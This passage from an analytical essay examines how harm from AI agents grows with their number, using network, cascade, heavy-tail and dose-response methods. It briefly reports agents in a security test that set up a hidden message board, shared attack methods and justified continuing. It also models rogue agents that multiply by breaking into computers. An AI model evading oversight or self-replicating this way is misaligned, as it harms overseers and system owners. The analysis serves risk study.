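| Brazilian cities | Calls to another user in the city | 0.19 | 1.5 times |
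| Moltbook, all 11 days | Comments and replies in a day | 0.11 | 1.3 times |
| Moltbook, from 31 January | Comments and replies in a day | −0.3 | half as many |

Other studies of Moltbook are single snapshots. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 4.2 connections per agent. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, found that agents had received comments from an average of 14.4 others, with a median of 6. These numbers can't be combined into a growth curve, because the samples differ and longer collection periods capture more contacts. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, counted 161,320 links among 17,417 agents, which put Moltbook close to the line that relates links to members in human networks. They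 inferred that its interactions grow with size much as human ones do, but they had only one data point, which isn't enough to measure growth.

The formula β = 1 + θ also assumes that contacts have consequences, and on Moltbook many seem to have had none. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* compared what agents wrote before and after they commented on somebody else's post. Their writing moved no closer to that post than chance would predict, and upvotes had no detectable effect on it. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, found that a typical discussion consisted of one prominent agent and many commenters who ignored each other. They report that 93.5% of posts up to March had no replies, whereas the earlier study found comments on 81% of posts up to 8 February, so this figure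 varies greatly between samples. Lu and colleagues also flagged 66% of the agents as possible puppet accounts.

Harm may spread between agents differently from writing style. An agent could ignore a thousand posts and still follow a malicious instruction in the next one. The study that found so little influence also found thousands of posts in which agents were minting memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies), which it cited as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly when they have an incentive. The θ for comments may therefore be a poor estimate of the θ for theft or sabotage.

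### Cascades

So far each contact has caused harm once. In a cascade, a harmful event triggers others, which may trigger more. If each event triggers R others on average, one initial event leads to R events in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average cascade has 2 events when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. Raising R by 0.05 increases the average size by 11% if R starts at 0.5, but doubles it if R starts at 0.9.

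Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution with R at 0.9, about 41% of initial events trigger nothing, while the standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the mean. A short trial could easily include only small cascades and badly underestimate the harm.

Cascades alone don't make harm grow faster than the number of agents. If R is 0.9 in both small and large populations, each initial event leads to an average of ten events, including itself. Total harm is then ten times what it would be without cascades but still proportional to N, so cascades raise the constant a in the power law and leave β at 1.

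β rises only if R rises with N. Suppose an event has a fixed chance of spreading along each contact, so that R grows as N^θ. If θ is 0.12, as in the Portuguese data, and R is 0.5 with 1,000 agents running at once, then with 10,000 agents R is 0.66 and the average cascade has 2.9 events. With 100,000 agents, R is 0.87 and the average is 7.6. If initial events are proportional to N, the local exponent is 1.17 over the first tenfold increase and 1.42 over the second. R would reach 1 at about 320,000 agents, where the formula no longer applies and only the population size or an intervention limits a cascade. A small θ can therefore matter much more when harm spreads than when each contact causes harm separately.

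Financial markets are the best-studied case, since much of the trading is automatic and every price change has a timestamp. In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated R for price changes in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which events arrive at some background rate and each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. R is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers, and also the share of all events triggered by earlier ones. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which would take the average cascade from 1.4 price changes to more than 3.3. Automated trading spread over the same years, so R looked to be rising as trading programs reacted to one another.

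A year later Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud studied the same contract and found no rise. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change dies away exponentially, and had fitted the model to short stretches of trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud found that the influence fades much more slowly and can last for days. Once they included this slow decay, R was close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. Traders' reactions had become faster, so more of them fell within the short stretches that the earlier method covered. Filimonov and Sornette replied that estimates near 1 can also be spurious, because a shift in the background rate can look like a cascade even if no event triggers any other.

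Investigators could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. If they linked only incidents that happened within an hour of each other, their estimate of R would rise as agents became faster, even if each incident still triggered as many others as before.

There is some evidence on how long chains of reactions among agents get, though most of it concerns reactions that aren't harmful. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) examined eight months of Moltbook discussions. If each comment triggered an average of one direct reply (R = 1), the depth and width of a discussion would both grow as the square root of its size. Instead, depth grew as size to the power of 0.1 and width as size to the power of 1.1. Larger discussions had many more replies near the top, but their chains of replies were barely longer, so these agents were not triggering one another in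 the way a runaway cascade requires.

The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looks more like contagion. According to Anderson, the agents set up a hidden message board during a security test, shared methods of attack there, and in at least one case justified continuing by saying that others were doing it. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Counting every agent that joined as triggered by the others would therefore overestimate R, much as a shift in the background rate does in a market.

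Anderson also cites two results that suggest harm grows more slowly. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of bad behavior between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anthropic found that a coordinated group of agents discovered about as many security flaws as separate agents using the same amount of compute. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents working at once can do more before defenders respond.

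## The view that harm changes in kind past some number

Interactions between pairs of agents and cascades can make harm grow very steeply, but the harm is still of the same kind as when N was small. A power law implies this, because if H = a·N^β is above zero for 10,000 agents, it is also above zero for one. But some harms require a minimum number of agents. One agent has nobody to collude with, and three agents can't overload a large website. Some researchers therefore doubt that a power law can describe how harm grows, whatever its exponent. Even careful measurements of smaller populations can't reveal a harm that is absent below some number of agents.

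*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* supports part of this view. It covers agents that compete for shared resources, pass work from one to the next or pool their decisions, and it reports frequent failures that no individual agent could account for. But comparing one agent with one group shows only that something changes between those two sizes. To find out where it changes, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at many sizes.

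### A naming game at many sizes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Ariel Flint and colleagues, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2026, uses the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. Two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and is not told that it belongs to a group. N here is the number of agents in one group.

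The researchers tested four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Every group consisted of copies of one model.

Querying a language model for every choice would be impractical in large groups. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers gave each model every possible memory, recorded the probability of each word, and had simulated agents choose words using those probabilities. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, in 2026, says this let them simulate groups of two to a million agents. The 2025 preprint reports a check of this method using Phi-4 agents that remembered three meetings. The recorded probabilities differed significantly from the model's own written answers for 4 of 64 memories, and about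 3 would be expected by chance.

Larger groups were more predictable. Wherever large groups could agree at all, every run above a critical size ended with the same word. That size was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". The winning word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although the individual agents started with nearly identical preferences.

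Some groups amplified a preference their members already had, others developed a preference that no member had at the start, and, most surprisingly, some reversed their members' preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups favoured "gay" once they had six or more agents. A test that stopped at five agents would have missed this. In the older, simpler version of the game, where each agent's bias is fixed, groups can only amplify a bias. Reversal seems to need agents whose choices change with what they remember.

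To explain the critical sizes, Flint and colleagues worked out what an infinitely large group would do. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation, because it replaces each agent's particular partners with the average of the whole population. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The double sum counts the agents that end a meeting with memory k, and the first term subtracts the agents that had it before the meeting.

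Nothing in this equation is random, so it predicts that a group starting with empty memories always ends in the same place. For some models and word pairs, agreement on the losing word is unstable, meaning a few dissenters would break it up. For others, agreement on either word would last, but a group with empty memories always drifts towards the same one. Small groups can still settle on the other word because of a few chance matches early on, but in large groups these chance effects average out. The calculation also accounts for the exceptions. Large Llama groups never settled on "less" or "more" because agreement on either word was unstable.

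The change at the critical size is less abrupt than it sounds. The table shows how often GPT groups settled on "African" when the alternative was "White". To turn these rates into a harm curve, suppose that every agent uses the word its group settled on, and that one of the two words does one unit of harm per use.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" | Average harm if "African" is the harmful word | Average harm if "White" is the harmful word |
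|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

If "African" is the harmful word, the local exponent is about 1.15 between 3 and 10 agents, 1.13 between 10 and 100, and 1.01 above 100. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that harm grows slightly faster than the number of agents at first and then in proportion to it. If "White" is the harmful word, harm rises, falls and disappears, which no power law can describe. A change in how groups behave can be hard to see in the totals, and it can also reduce harm.

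Flint and colleagues make clear that the bias they measured is a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. Nobody was harmed. The set-up is also artificial, since any agent could meet any other and the researchers chose word pairs already known to bring out bias. When they let agents add short reasons for their choices, bias still grew with group size, but they have not yet tested whether reversals still occur in that version. They argue that nobody should assume, without checking, that collusion or deception is unaffected by group size. That seems right, but those harms need their own tests, because the naming game can't show how they would change with group size.

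### Rogue agents that start more agents

In the naming game the experimenter sets N, but the rogue agents that Crawley and Tanaka model can increase it themselves by breaking into computers. The equation for their growth is

τ·dN/dt = N·[κ·p(N) − μ]

N is the number of rogue agents active at once, τ is the average length of an attempt to break in, and p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds. After a success, each existing agent adds κ new ones on average. During each attempt, the population loses a share μ of its agents to causes such as shutdowns and expired credentials. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which is 20% in the paper's illustration.

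If the agents work separately, each has the same chance of success however many there are, so N makes no difference to whether the population grows. Cooperation changes this because p rises with N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆)·(N/16)^(−g)

p₁₆ is the chance of success with 16 agents, which they set at 10%, and g measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. They use a g of 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. That small gain is still enough to produce the threshold at about 463 agents. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported in 1932 that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

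The threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions. One is that a single success lets every agent add more agents, so that 1,000 agents gain ten times as many recruits as 100 would. This could happen if the agents found a flaw that all of them could exploit. If each success instead added a fixed number of agents, such as the number that fit on one stolen server, losses would still grow with the population but gains would not, so growth would eventually stop. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that there are always more computers to steal, that larger populations are no easier to detect, and that agents divide the search without repeating each other's work.

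They relax the last of these assumptions themselves. If agents partly duplicate each other's work, the threshold in the example moves to about 1,700. If a shared communication channel becomes a bottleneck, the threshold is about 550, and there is none when g is below 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less effective, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

The data are limited to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, one on exploiting known software flaws and one on difficult web searches. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can start more agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted a separate g for each of five levels of reasoning effort, with three data points per curve. On the software flaws benchmark, g ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With everything else in the example unchanged, the threshold could be anywhere from about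 90 to about 1,800 agents. Crawley and Tanaka describe these fits as a consistency check and warn against extrapolating from them.

### Overload without communication

Agents can cross a threshold without cooperating, or even knowing about each other, if they all use something with limited capacity. Consider a website with one server, where requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average response time is

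T = T₀/(1 − load)

T₀ is the response time when the server is idle, and load is the share of its capacity in use. Response time is twice T₀ at 50% load, 10 times T₀ at 90%, and 100 times T₀ at 99%.

If requests from 1,000 agents would use the whole capacity, these loads correspond to 500, 900 and 990 agents. Going from 900 to 990 agents is a 10% increase, but it makes waits ten times as long, which is a local exponent of about 24. At 1,000 agents the queue never settles at a steady length, and above 1,000 it grows for as long as the agents keep sending requests.

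Something like this has been happening to museums and libraries. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download a page and then follow every link on it. (Crawlers are much simpler than the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, but a server still has to answer their requests.) Weinberg (2025) surveyed institutions with online collections for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen traffic rise, and 27 of those blamed AI training bots. Weinberg acknowledges that affected institutions were more likely to reply, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

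Many of the institutions noticed the bots only when their collections went offline. In an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline?* (2025), Weinberg gave the example of a first swarm of bots that raises a server's load from 15% to 35%, which staff may not notice. The system breaks when a later swarm takes the load to 90%. By the queue formula, the first swarm would raise response times from 1.2 to 1.5 times T₀, and the later one would raise them to 10 times T₀. Many traffic-counting tools also leave bots out, which made the bots harder to notice.

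Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, reported severe slowdowns at a small gaming news site while bots were copying its archives. Measuring how much one bot slows the site and multiplying by 90,000 would not have predicted the slowdowns.

### Telling a threshold from a steep curve

With only a few data points, a threshold and a steep smooth curve look the same. Toxicologists have similar trouble deciding whether a chemical has a safe dose. The distinction matters for policy because limiting the number of agents can prevent the harm if there is a true threshold, but only reduces it if the curve is smooth. The methods physicists use to identify abrupt changes, such as freezing, could help tell the two apart.

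A true transition gets sharper as the system gets larger. For example, at 90% load a single server takes 10 times as long as when idle, but ten servers sharing one queue take only 1.7 times as long, because a request waits only if all ten are busy. With ten servers, most of the delay comes in the last few per cent before full load. This comparison works because the number of servers increases along with the number of agents. Adding agents to a fixed system moves it along one curve and can't show whether the curve would be sharper in a larger system. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) applies the physicists' approach to language models, in a setup where identical agents on a square grid answer yes or no. The transition point can also shift with system size, as the point of collapse does in some simulated markets.

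The naming game results are mixed by this standard. Agreement on "African" in the GPT groups rose gradually, from 60% with 3 agents to 98% with 100. But the effect of a small asymmetry between the words sharpens as groups grow, swaying a few groups of three and practically every group of 1,000.

Near a threshold, repeated runs at the same setting should also split into two groups with few results in between, whereas on a steep smooth curve they scatter around a single average. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* gives a clear example. Fifty agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B saw one another's opinions on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, and updated their own one at a time. When they started evenly divided, they settled on self-identification. When 70% started in favour of biological sex, some runs ended nearly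 unanimous for that position and others nearly unanimous for self-identification. When 90% did, practically every run stayed with biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every run ended in favour of renewables.

This test works well in simulations, where every run has the same set-up. In real data, two clusters may just mean there are two kinds of operator, one careful and one careless.

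Past some thresholds, reducing the number of agents also doesn't immediately undo the harm, which physicists call hysteresis. In the same study, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always favoured biological sex to the 50 ordinary ones. The group's opinion changed and did not change back when the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps, and opinion flipped at a different number on the way up than on the way down. This stepped test is weaker evidence of hysteresis, because a group that was merely slow to respond would lag in the same way, and the researchers allowed only 50 updates, about one per agent, before measuring at each step.

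These experiments varied the number of stubborn agents but kept the number of ordinary agents at 50. They therefore show a threshold in the harmful fraction, and a separate experiment would be needed to test for a threshold in N. More than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma groups could get stuck in this way, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Hysteresis is good evidence of a threshold, but its absence doesn't rule one out. As The Scholarly Kitchen notes, an overloaded server can return to normal once the swarm moves on, usually within an hour or two. By contrast, once there were more than 463 of Crawley and Tanaka's rogue agents, they would keep multiplying even if people stopped launching agents.

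### More incidents reveal more kinds of incident

Outside the laboratory, evidence for a change in kind will often be a list of incidents that includes types nobody saw when there were fewer agents. But a longer list contains more types anyway, because rare ones need many incidents before they turn up. Ecologists have this problem when they compare a net holding 200 insects with one holding 20. Their correction, rarefaction, is to work out how many species a random 20 of the 200 would be expected to contain:

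E[S_m] = Σ_i [1 − C(n − n_i, m)/C(n, m)]

For agents, n is the total number of incidents in the larger record, n_i is the number of type i, and m is the size of the smaller record. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m incidents from n. Each term in the sum is the chance that a random sample of m incidents from the larger record includes at least one of type i.

Suppose a large fleet has 200 incidents of nine types, with counts of 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a smaller fleet has 20 incidents of five types. A random 20 incidents from the large fleet would contain 4.8 types on average, so its larger number of incidents can account for the four extra types, without new kinds of harm having appeared as the number of agents grew. If the smaller fleet's 20 incidents had all been of two types, the difference would need another explanation.

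Rarefaction assumes that incidents are independent. If one flaw causes 50 identical incidents in a day, they provide little more information than one would, so an analyst should probably count them as one. The result also depends on who sorts the incidents, since a team with 200 reports to read may draw finer distinctions than a team with 20.

A short record also cannot show that a type of harm is impossible in small populations. A type that makes up 14% of all incidents would be missing from about 5% of records containing 20 incidents. The naming game avoids this problem because the researchers could run as many groups of five as they liked.

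## The view that apparent acceleration is often a statistical artefact

Sceptics think much of the apparent acceleration arises because a longer list of incidents is likely to contain rarer kinds of harm and a bigger worst case. If losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up most of the total, the total can grow faster than the number of agents even when no agent affects any other and each is as dangerous as before. Better reporting and more capable agents can also make harm seem to accelerate, but heavy-tailed losses would do so even with perfect records and identical agents.

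### How a few large losses can imitate acceleration

Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 0.8, losses above $10 million are about a sixth as common as losses above $1 million.

If n independent losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail exponent α, the expected number above x is n·(m/x)^α. This number falls to 1 at x = m·n^(1/α), which is roughly the size of the largest loss. If the minimum is $1,000 and α is 0.8, the largest of 100 losses will be around $316,000 and the largest of 1,000 will be around $5.6 million, or about 18 times as large.

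When α is above 1, the ordinary losses eventually add up to much more than the largest one, and the total grows in proportion to n. When α is below 1, they never do. The largest loss remains a substantial share of the total however many losses there are, so the typical total grows as fast as the largest loss:

typical total ∝ n^(1/α)

With α at 0.8, doubling the number of losses multiplies the typical total by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. If the number of losses is proportional to the number of agents, β will be 1 for the number of incidents but about 1.25 for total losses.

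"Typical" here means the median, because the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The average of observed losses never settles, because occasional record losses push it up. Real losses have a limit, however, and once they start to reach it, growth becomes proportional again. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, reply that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better and that imposing a limit can give misleading results.

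### Tail exponents for data breaches

There are no systematic histories of insurance claims for AI agents, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out, so nobody can yet estimate α for them from claims. The nearest evidence comes from data breaches and other cyber losses.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, and found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records stolen in large breaches. The number of breaches per month had levelled off in mid-2006, and their size distribution had hardly changed since 2000. Even so, Maillart and Sornette calculated that the total number of stolen records would grow as time to the power of about 1.4.

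A few years later, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) reached a different conclusion in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. Between 2007 and 2015 the tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37, so very large breaches became relatively more common, but breach size also had a maximum, which was about 200 million records by 2015. With an exponent of 0.5, the largest breach should reach that maximum after about 60 breaches, and the total number of records breached should then grow in proportion to the number of breaches. Instead, the total kept growing faster than the number of breaches. They concluded that breaches really were getting larger, and that a heavy tail alone could not explain the faster growth.

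Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no such growth in either the size or the frequency of 2,253 American breaches over a decade. They thought heavy tails could explain the alarming increases in industry reports, one of which described a fivefold rise in exposed identities in a single year. Of the more than 20 distributions they tried, only the lognormal fitted the breach sizes, though the largest breaches deviated from it. Both teams could be right, because the largest breaches may have grown while the typical breach did not. Edwards and colleagues modelled American breaches of every size, while Wheatley and colleagues modelled only large ones worldwide.

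The newest estimate is close to the first. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss, and its tail exponent was 0.74. They report 1.74, which is the exponent of the probability density and is always one higher. A lognormal distribution fitted about as well as the power law.

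| Source | What it measures | Tail exponent α | Growth exponent 1/α if there is no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records per breach, 2000–2008 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per large breach, 2007 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per large breach, 2015 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Studies cited by Chen and Wang | Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
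| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per event, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | 1.4 |

If losses from agents had tails like these and no maximum, β for total losses would be at least 1.35 even if the agents did not interact. That is well above the 1.15 for crime in cities.

### Lognormal losses and a shuffling test

Losses with a finite mean can create the same illusion. A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation is σ. The expected total of n such losses is exactly proportional to n. But a small platform will usually have had none of the rare, huge losses that pull up the mean, so its total is usually below what its size would predict. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, worked this out for wages in cities. The local exponent is roughly

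β ≈ σ/√(2·ln n)

when n is below e^(σ²/2), and 1 when n is above it.

For a lognormal distribution, this boundary equals the mean divided by the median, so it is easy to estimate. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports a mean loss about 160 times the median, which would make σ about 3.2 if the losses were exactly lognormal. Comparing platforms with around 20 losses each would then give a β of about 1.3, and the apparent acceleration would fade as platforms passed 160 losses. Because n counts losses, a platform with a million agents and 20 losses would still be below the boundary. The boundary is only approximate. In simulations by Gómez-Liévano and colleagues, β began to drift above 1 when σ was about 3, even though the smallest city had 10,000 people, about a hundred times the boundary.

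They also devised a test to separate real effects from this artefact. In Colombia, average wages in a municipality grow with the number of workers to the power of 0.060, which means a β of 1.06 for total wages. When they shuffled 6.6 million workers at random among 553 municipalities, keeping the size of each municipality fixed, the exponent for average wages fell to 0.001, so chance could not have produced the original pattern. When they repeated the test with only one worker in a thousand, the exponent was 0.072 before shuffling and 0.070 afterwards, so this smaller sample could not distinguish a real effect from an artefact.

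The same test would work for agents. An analyst would shuffle the recorded losses among platforms, keeping the number of losses on each platform fixed, and estimate β again. If β hardly changed, the test would show no sign that individual losses were worse on larger platforms.

### Modelling counts and sizes separately

A more general remedy is to model the number of incidents separately from the size of each loss. A negative binomial regression can relate the number of incidents to the number of agents, and a second model can relate the size of each loss to the number of agents on the platform where it happened. The second model should use the median or another percentile, because a single disaster can greatly shift the mean. If the number of incidents grows in proportion to the number of agents and the size of losses doesn't depend on it, heavy-tailed losses are enough to explain an accelerating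 total.

Wheatley and colleagues' data on listed American companies show why both models are necessary. The frequency of breaches grew with a company's market value to the power of 0.6. The 90th percentile of breach size grew with market value to the power of 0.66, levelling off above $10 billion. Both exponents are below 1, but if the average breach grew at the same rate as the 90th percentile, total losses would grow with market value to the power of 1.26, which is faster than company size. This would not be an artefact of the heavy tail, because breaches at larger companies really were larger.

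Separate models can still mislead if one flaw can cause anywhere from one incident to a million, because the number of incidents is then heavy-tailed too. This is another reason to count incidents with a common cause as one.

### Disputes over noise and city boundaries

Sceptics also dispute many of the exponents reported for cities.

*Is this scaling nonlinear?* fits 15 sets of city data with five models of random variation. Most of the differences between the models concern how the variance grows with the mean:

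variance ∝ mean^δ

Ordinary regression on logarithms assumes that δ is 2, which gives a village as much weight as a city of a million people. A lower δ gives large cities more weight. For cinema attendance in European cities, ordinary regression gave a β of 1.46, while a similar model that estimated δ from the data gave 1.00. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, β ranged from 0.61 to 1.13 depending on the model. Half of all Brazilians live in the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities, so a curve that fits most municipalities may not fit the ones where half the population lives.

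The paper ultimately classifies four datasets as linear, four as superlinear, three as sublinear and four as inconclusive. For 12 of the 15, none of the five models was statistically compatible with the data, so those classifications depend on comparisons between poorly fitting models. But some results were robust, such as the exponent for economic output in American cities, which stayed between 1.11 and 1.14 in all five models.

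In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. They varied how dense an area had to be to count as urban, how many of its residents had to commute to a city to make it part of that city, and how many people a settlement needed to be included. Most measures, including total income, grew in proportion to population whatever the boundaries. Patents grew faster than population when the analysis included every city with at least 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 the data were consistent with proportional growth.

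England and Wales may be unusual, since Arcaute and colleagues suspected that London's dominance affects the whole system. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn defended the city exponents, citing extensive evidence that many properties of cities are not proportional to their size.

The boundaries of agent systems are no more obvious than those of cities. Suppose a small company has 100 agents and 10 incidents a month, and a large one has 1,000 agents and 100 incidents, so β is 1. The large company also passes work to 1,000 agents run by contractors, which cause another 20 incidents. If an analyst includes both the contractors' agents and their incidents, β is 0.83. If the company's register includes the contractors' incidents but not their agents, β is 1.08. An analyst could, like Arcaute and colleagues, estimate β for every plausible boundary and report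 the whole range.

Altmann (2020), in *Spatial interactions in urban scaling laws*, criticises standard methods for treating each city as independent of its neighbours. Two companies that use the same contractors may likewise have problems in the same month, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated companies would.

### How many platforms a study would need

Even with the right boundaries and the right model of noise, there may be too few platforms to measure β precisely. In an ordinary regression on logarithms,

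standard error of β ≈ s/(d·√k)

where k is the number of platforms, d is the standard deviation of log N across them, and s is the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of log H around the fitted line. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

Suppose there are 30 platforms, s is 0.5 and d is 1. Harm on a typical platform differs from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.6, and a typical platform's size differs from the middle platform's by a factor of 2.7. The 95% interval for β is about ±0.18. An estimate of 1.15 would have an interval of 0.97 to 1.33, which is too wide to rule out proportional growth. If β really were 1.15, only a little over a third of such studies would rule out proportional growth. Those studies would be the ones with estimates above about 1.18, so they would exaggerate the acceleration.

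A wider range of platform sizes makes the estimate much more precise. If d is 2.3, a typical platform differs from the middle one by a factor of ten, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.08. The interval around an estimate of 1.15 would then exclude 1. Getting the same precision with d at 1 would take about 160 platforms.

Total losses would probably be harder to measure than this, because heavy tails increase the residual spread. If s were 1.5, with 30 platforms and d at 1, the interval would be ±0.54. These intervals also exclude error from the choice of model. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, the exponent of 1.46 for cinema attendance had an error bar of 0.19 even with 221 cities, and changing the noise model moved the exponent by 0.46.

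### Why heavy tails still matter

People who expect harm to accelerate can accept the sceptics' mathematics and still worry about the total harm. If α were 0.7, ten times as many independent agents would typically do about 27 times as much damage, even though the explanation is statistical.

Heavy tails also undermine insurance. With α below 1, the typical loss per agent rises as the fleet grows, so pooling more agents doesn't help. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that most cyber losses between 2008 and 2020 had tails this heavy, and warned that this could threaten the insurability of cyber risk.

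Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that a cyber event costing $200 billion would happen about once every 206 years, and note that insurers have already coped with natural disasters of that size. But their estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years and assumes that events stay as frequent as they were from 2020 to 2024. If agents made such events ten times as frequent, the expected wait would fall to about 21 years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that agents' losses may not be independent, because more than 80% of deployments rely on three model providers.

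Interaction can also produce a heavy tail, so finding one does not show that interaction is absent. Suppose each event in a cascade triggers R others on average. When R is very close to 1, the chance that the cascade exceeds x events falls roughly as x^(−0.5) over a wide range of sizes. This tail exponent of 0.5 is within the range Wheatley and colleagues found for data breaches. They suggest that cascades of failures may explain the extreme sizes of many kinds of disaster.

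An analyst who treated each cascade as one independent loss might find that the number of losses was proportional to the number of agents, and that the sizes of the losses didn't depend on how many agents there were. The analyst would naturally conclude that the agents weren't interacting, even if interaction had caused nearly all the harm. Shuffling the losses among platforms wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it leaves the size of each loss unchanged. The analyst would have to trace how each loss spread from one agent to another.

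## What dose-response methods from epidemiology can decide

A doctor who finds a tumour usually can't tell whether radiation caused it. Epidemiologists therefore compare cancer rates among people who received different doses to work out how harm grows with dose. The same approach could help with AI agents when nobody can trace each loss to its source.

### Four shapes of curve

A dose-response curve shows how the risk of a harm changes with exposure. Radiation researchers measure dose in grays (Gy) or thousandths of a gray (mGy). They usually express harm as excess relative risk, the proportional increase over the rate without radiation. An excess relative risk of 0.5 at 1 Gy means that people who received that dose get cancer at 1.5 times the rate without radiation.

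Most disputes are about four shapes of the dose-response curve. In the table, d is the dose, and b, c, k and D are constants that the analyst estimates from the data.

| Shape | Excess risk at dose d | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear without threshold | b·d | 1 |
| Threshold at D | 0 up to D, then b·(d − D) | Very high just above D, then falls towards 1 |
| Curving upward | b·d + c·d² | Between 1 and 2 |
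| Steeper at low dose | b·d·e^(−k·d) | Below 1 |

These exponents apply only to the harm that agents add. If 1% of a payment service's users would lose money to fraud even without agents, an analyst who left that 1% in the total would underestimate the exponent.

The usual way to check for a curve is to fit a straight line, add a squared term and measure how much the fit improves with a likelihood ratio test. If the straight line is correct, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large datasets. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can also compare shapes that aren't extensions of each other. It penalises a model by two points for each estimated constant.

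Segmented regression fits one curve below a chosen dose and another above it, so that people with high doses don't determine the slope at low ones. Splines join several short curves smoothly, which can reveal an unexpected bend. With few cases, however, a spline will also bend to fit chance variation.

### Atomic-bomb survivors

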